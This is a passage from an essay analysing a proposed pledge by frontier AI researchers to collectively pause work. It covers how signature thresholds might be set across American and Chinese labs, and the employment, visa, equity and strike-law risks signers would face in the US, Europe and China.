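Using the same N for every laboratory creates another problem. An N of 100 would be under 1 per cent of OpenAI's staff by the LinkedIn count, but half the staff of a hypothetical laboratory with 200 people. The pledge could take effect at a low N without slowing the large companies much, while small laboratories could not reach a high N. A percentage would be fairer, but someone would have to decide whom to count.

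### Whose signatures count

Suppose that American developers have 4,000 eligible staff, Chinese developers have another 4,000, and a pledge takes effect when 50 per cent of eligible staff have signed. (These numbers, and those in the table, are invented.) If only staff at American developers count and 60 per cent of them sign, the pledge takes effect with 2,400 signatures. If staff at Chinese developers also count and 5 per cent of them sign, the pledge has 2,600 of 8,000 possible signatures, or 32.5 per cent, and does not take effect.

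The same 2,400 Americans are willing to stop work in both cases, but none of them stop in the second. So few Chinese researchers sign that 95 per cent of the Americans would have to sign before the joint pledge took effect.

| Americans who sign | Chinese who sign | Only Americans count | One joint trigger of 50% | Separate triggers of 50%, both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | Takes effect | Fails at 32.5% | Fails |
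| 95% | 5% | Takes effect | Takes effect at 50% | Fails |
| 60% | 40% | Takes effect | Takes effect at 50% | Fails |
| 45% | 60% | Fails | Takes effect at 52.5% | Fails |
| 60% | 55% | Takes effect | Takes effect at 57.5% | Takes effect |

A joint trigger counts all signatures equally, although an American signature does nothing to slow a Chinese company. In the second row, the joint pledge takes effect while 3,800 of the 4,000 Chinese staff keep working. Anyone who signed because the pledge was supposed to include China would feel cheated. Separate triggers prevent this, but they make the pledge the hardest to start.

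The comments on the July statement suggest that some people would sign one version of a pledge but not another, so counting only the Americans may not solve the problem. Suppose that a third of the 2,400 Americans would stop only if the Chinese had to stop as well. An American pledge would then get 1,600 signatures, or 40 per cent, and fail too. The proposal's author asked readers whether a worthwhile version could do without Chinese researchers. The organisers could settle this fairly cheaply by offering different versions to different people in the first-stage survey.

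A pledge could also have two stages. Each American researcher might promise to stop work for one month once half of the American researchers had signed, and for three months if a fifth of the Chinese researchers had signed as well. Those willing to stop without Chinese participation could sign both promises, and those who insist on it could sign only the second. A lower Chinese threshold makes sense because Chinese researchers probably risk more by signing, but it would also slow their companies less.

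Eligibility also depends on which employees count. Half of the staff in Trask's table would be about 13,100 people, twelve times as many as had signed the July statement. If only those who train and improve models could sign, the organisers would need far fewer signatures and each would matter more. Eligibility would have to be based on the work people do, since many at Anthropic and OpenAI have the title "member of technical staff". A fixed list of eligible staff would also help, because otherwise a company could push the percentage who had signed back below the trigger by hiring a thousand salespeople.

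### What an American employee would risk

Most American employers can dismiss people for almost any reason. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union, but it doesn't protect supervisors and may not cover a protest about how fast a company develops its product. It also generally doesn't protect employees who refuse part of their job while still drawing their pay. Turning up and working only on safety may therefore be legally riskier than a full walkout, even though it looks like the mildest form of the proposed pledge.

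American technology companies have dismissed protesters before. Google fired about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with Israel.

Foreign employees who join a pause could lose their right to stay in the United States as well as their jobs. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the country was educated elsewhere, mostly in China and India. Some have become citizens or permanent residents, but anyone on an H-1B work visa who loses a job has 60 days to find a new sponsor. If many researchers lost their jobs at once, the most likely sponsors would be the companies they had walked out of, or competitors that had not joined the pause.

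AI companies also pay their staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, gradually, often over four years. Suppose a researcher has $2 million of shares vesting evenly over four years. If the company paused vesting during three months of unpaid leave, the researcher would receive $125,000 three months late. If it dismissed the researcher after one year, they would lose $1.5 million. Organisers therefore have good reason to negotiate approved leave wherever they can.

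Non-compete clauses are a smaller worry, because California refuses to enforce nearly all of them. A researcher dismissed there can start at another AI company the next day. This makes signing less frightening, but a company outside the pledge could then hire the people who had tried to slow the field down.

### Europe and China

European staff have more protection from dismissal, since most countries there require an employer to give a valid reason, but strike law is less helpful. German courts generally allow a strike only if a union calls it to win a collective agreement. In Britain a union must ballot its members first, and the dispute must be with their own employer over matters such as pay and conditions. French employees each have a right to strike, but they must exercise it together and over demands connected with their work. A walkout meant to slow AI worldwide would be hard to justify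 under any of these rules, so staff at Mistral and at Google DeepMind in London might do better to take leave.

European employers can often enforce a non-compete clause, though in Germany they must pay the person at least half their former earnings while it applies, for up to two years. That is almost ideal for a slowdown, because it keeps the researcher away from competitors' frontier work at the old employer's expense.

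Chinese law also allows non-compete clauses of up to two years for senior technical staff, with compensation. But the larger risks there come from the state. China removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982, and the only legal unions belong to a federation under the Communist Party. Striking isn't a crime in itself, but strike organisers have no legal protection. The pledge proposal predicts that Chinese signers will face closer government scrutiny, and possibly consequences beyond losing a job.

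Chinese technology workers have still organised. In 2019, programmers started an online protest called 996.ICU against working from nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week. The name was a joke that such hours would put people in intensive care. They used GitHub, an American code-sharing site, where they could stay anonymous. Chinese authorities were reluctant to block the site because the industry depended on it. Hundreds of thousands of users marked the page as a favourite, and several Chinese companies restricted access to it in their browsers. In 2021, China's highest court declared such schedules illegal.

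This is some evidence that Chinese staff will act together when they can hide their names, but much weaker evidence that they would join a pledge on AI. The programmers wanted shorter hours that they were already entitled to under Chinese law, and they didn't have to stop work or reveal who they were. The government had no strong reason to defend the companies, whereas it regards AI as critical to the country's modernisation.

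The proposed pledge would publish every signer's name once it took effect, which is when Chinese researchers would most want anonymity. Organisers could let Chinese signers stay unnamed and have a trusted third party confirm the total, but the Americans would have to believe a number they couldn't check. It is also unclear who should keep the names. The Chinese government could get access to a website hosted in China, and officials could portray one hosted in the United States as foreign interference in a strategic industry.
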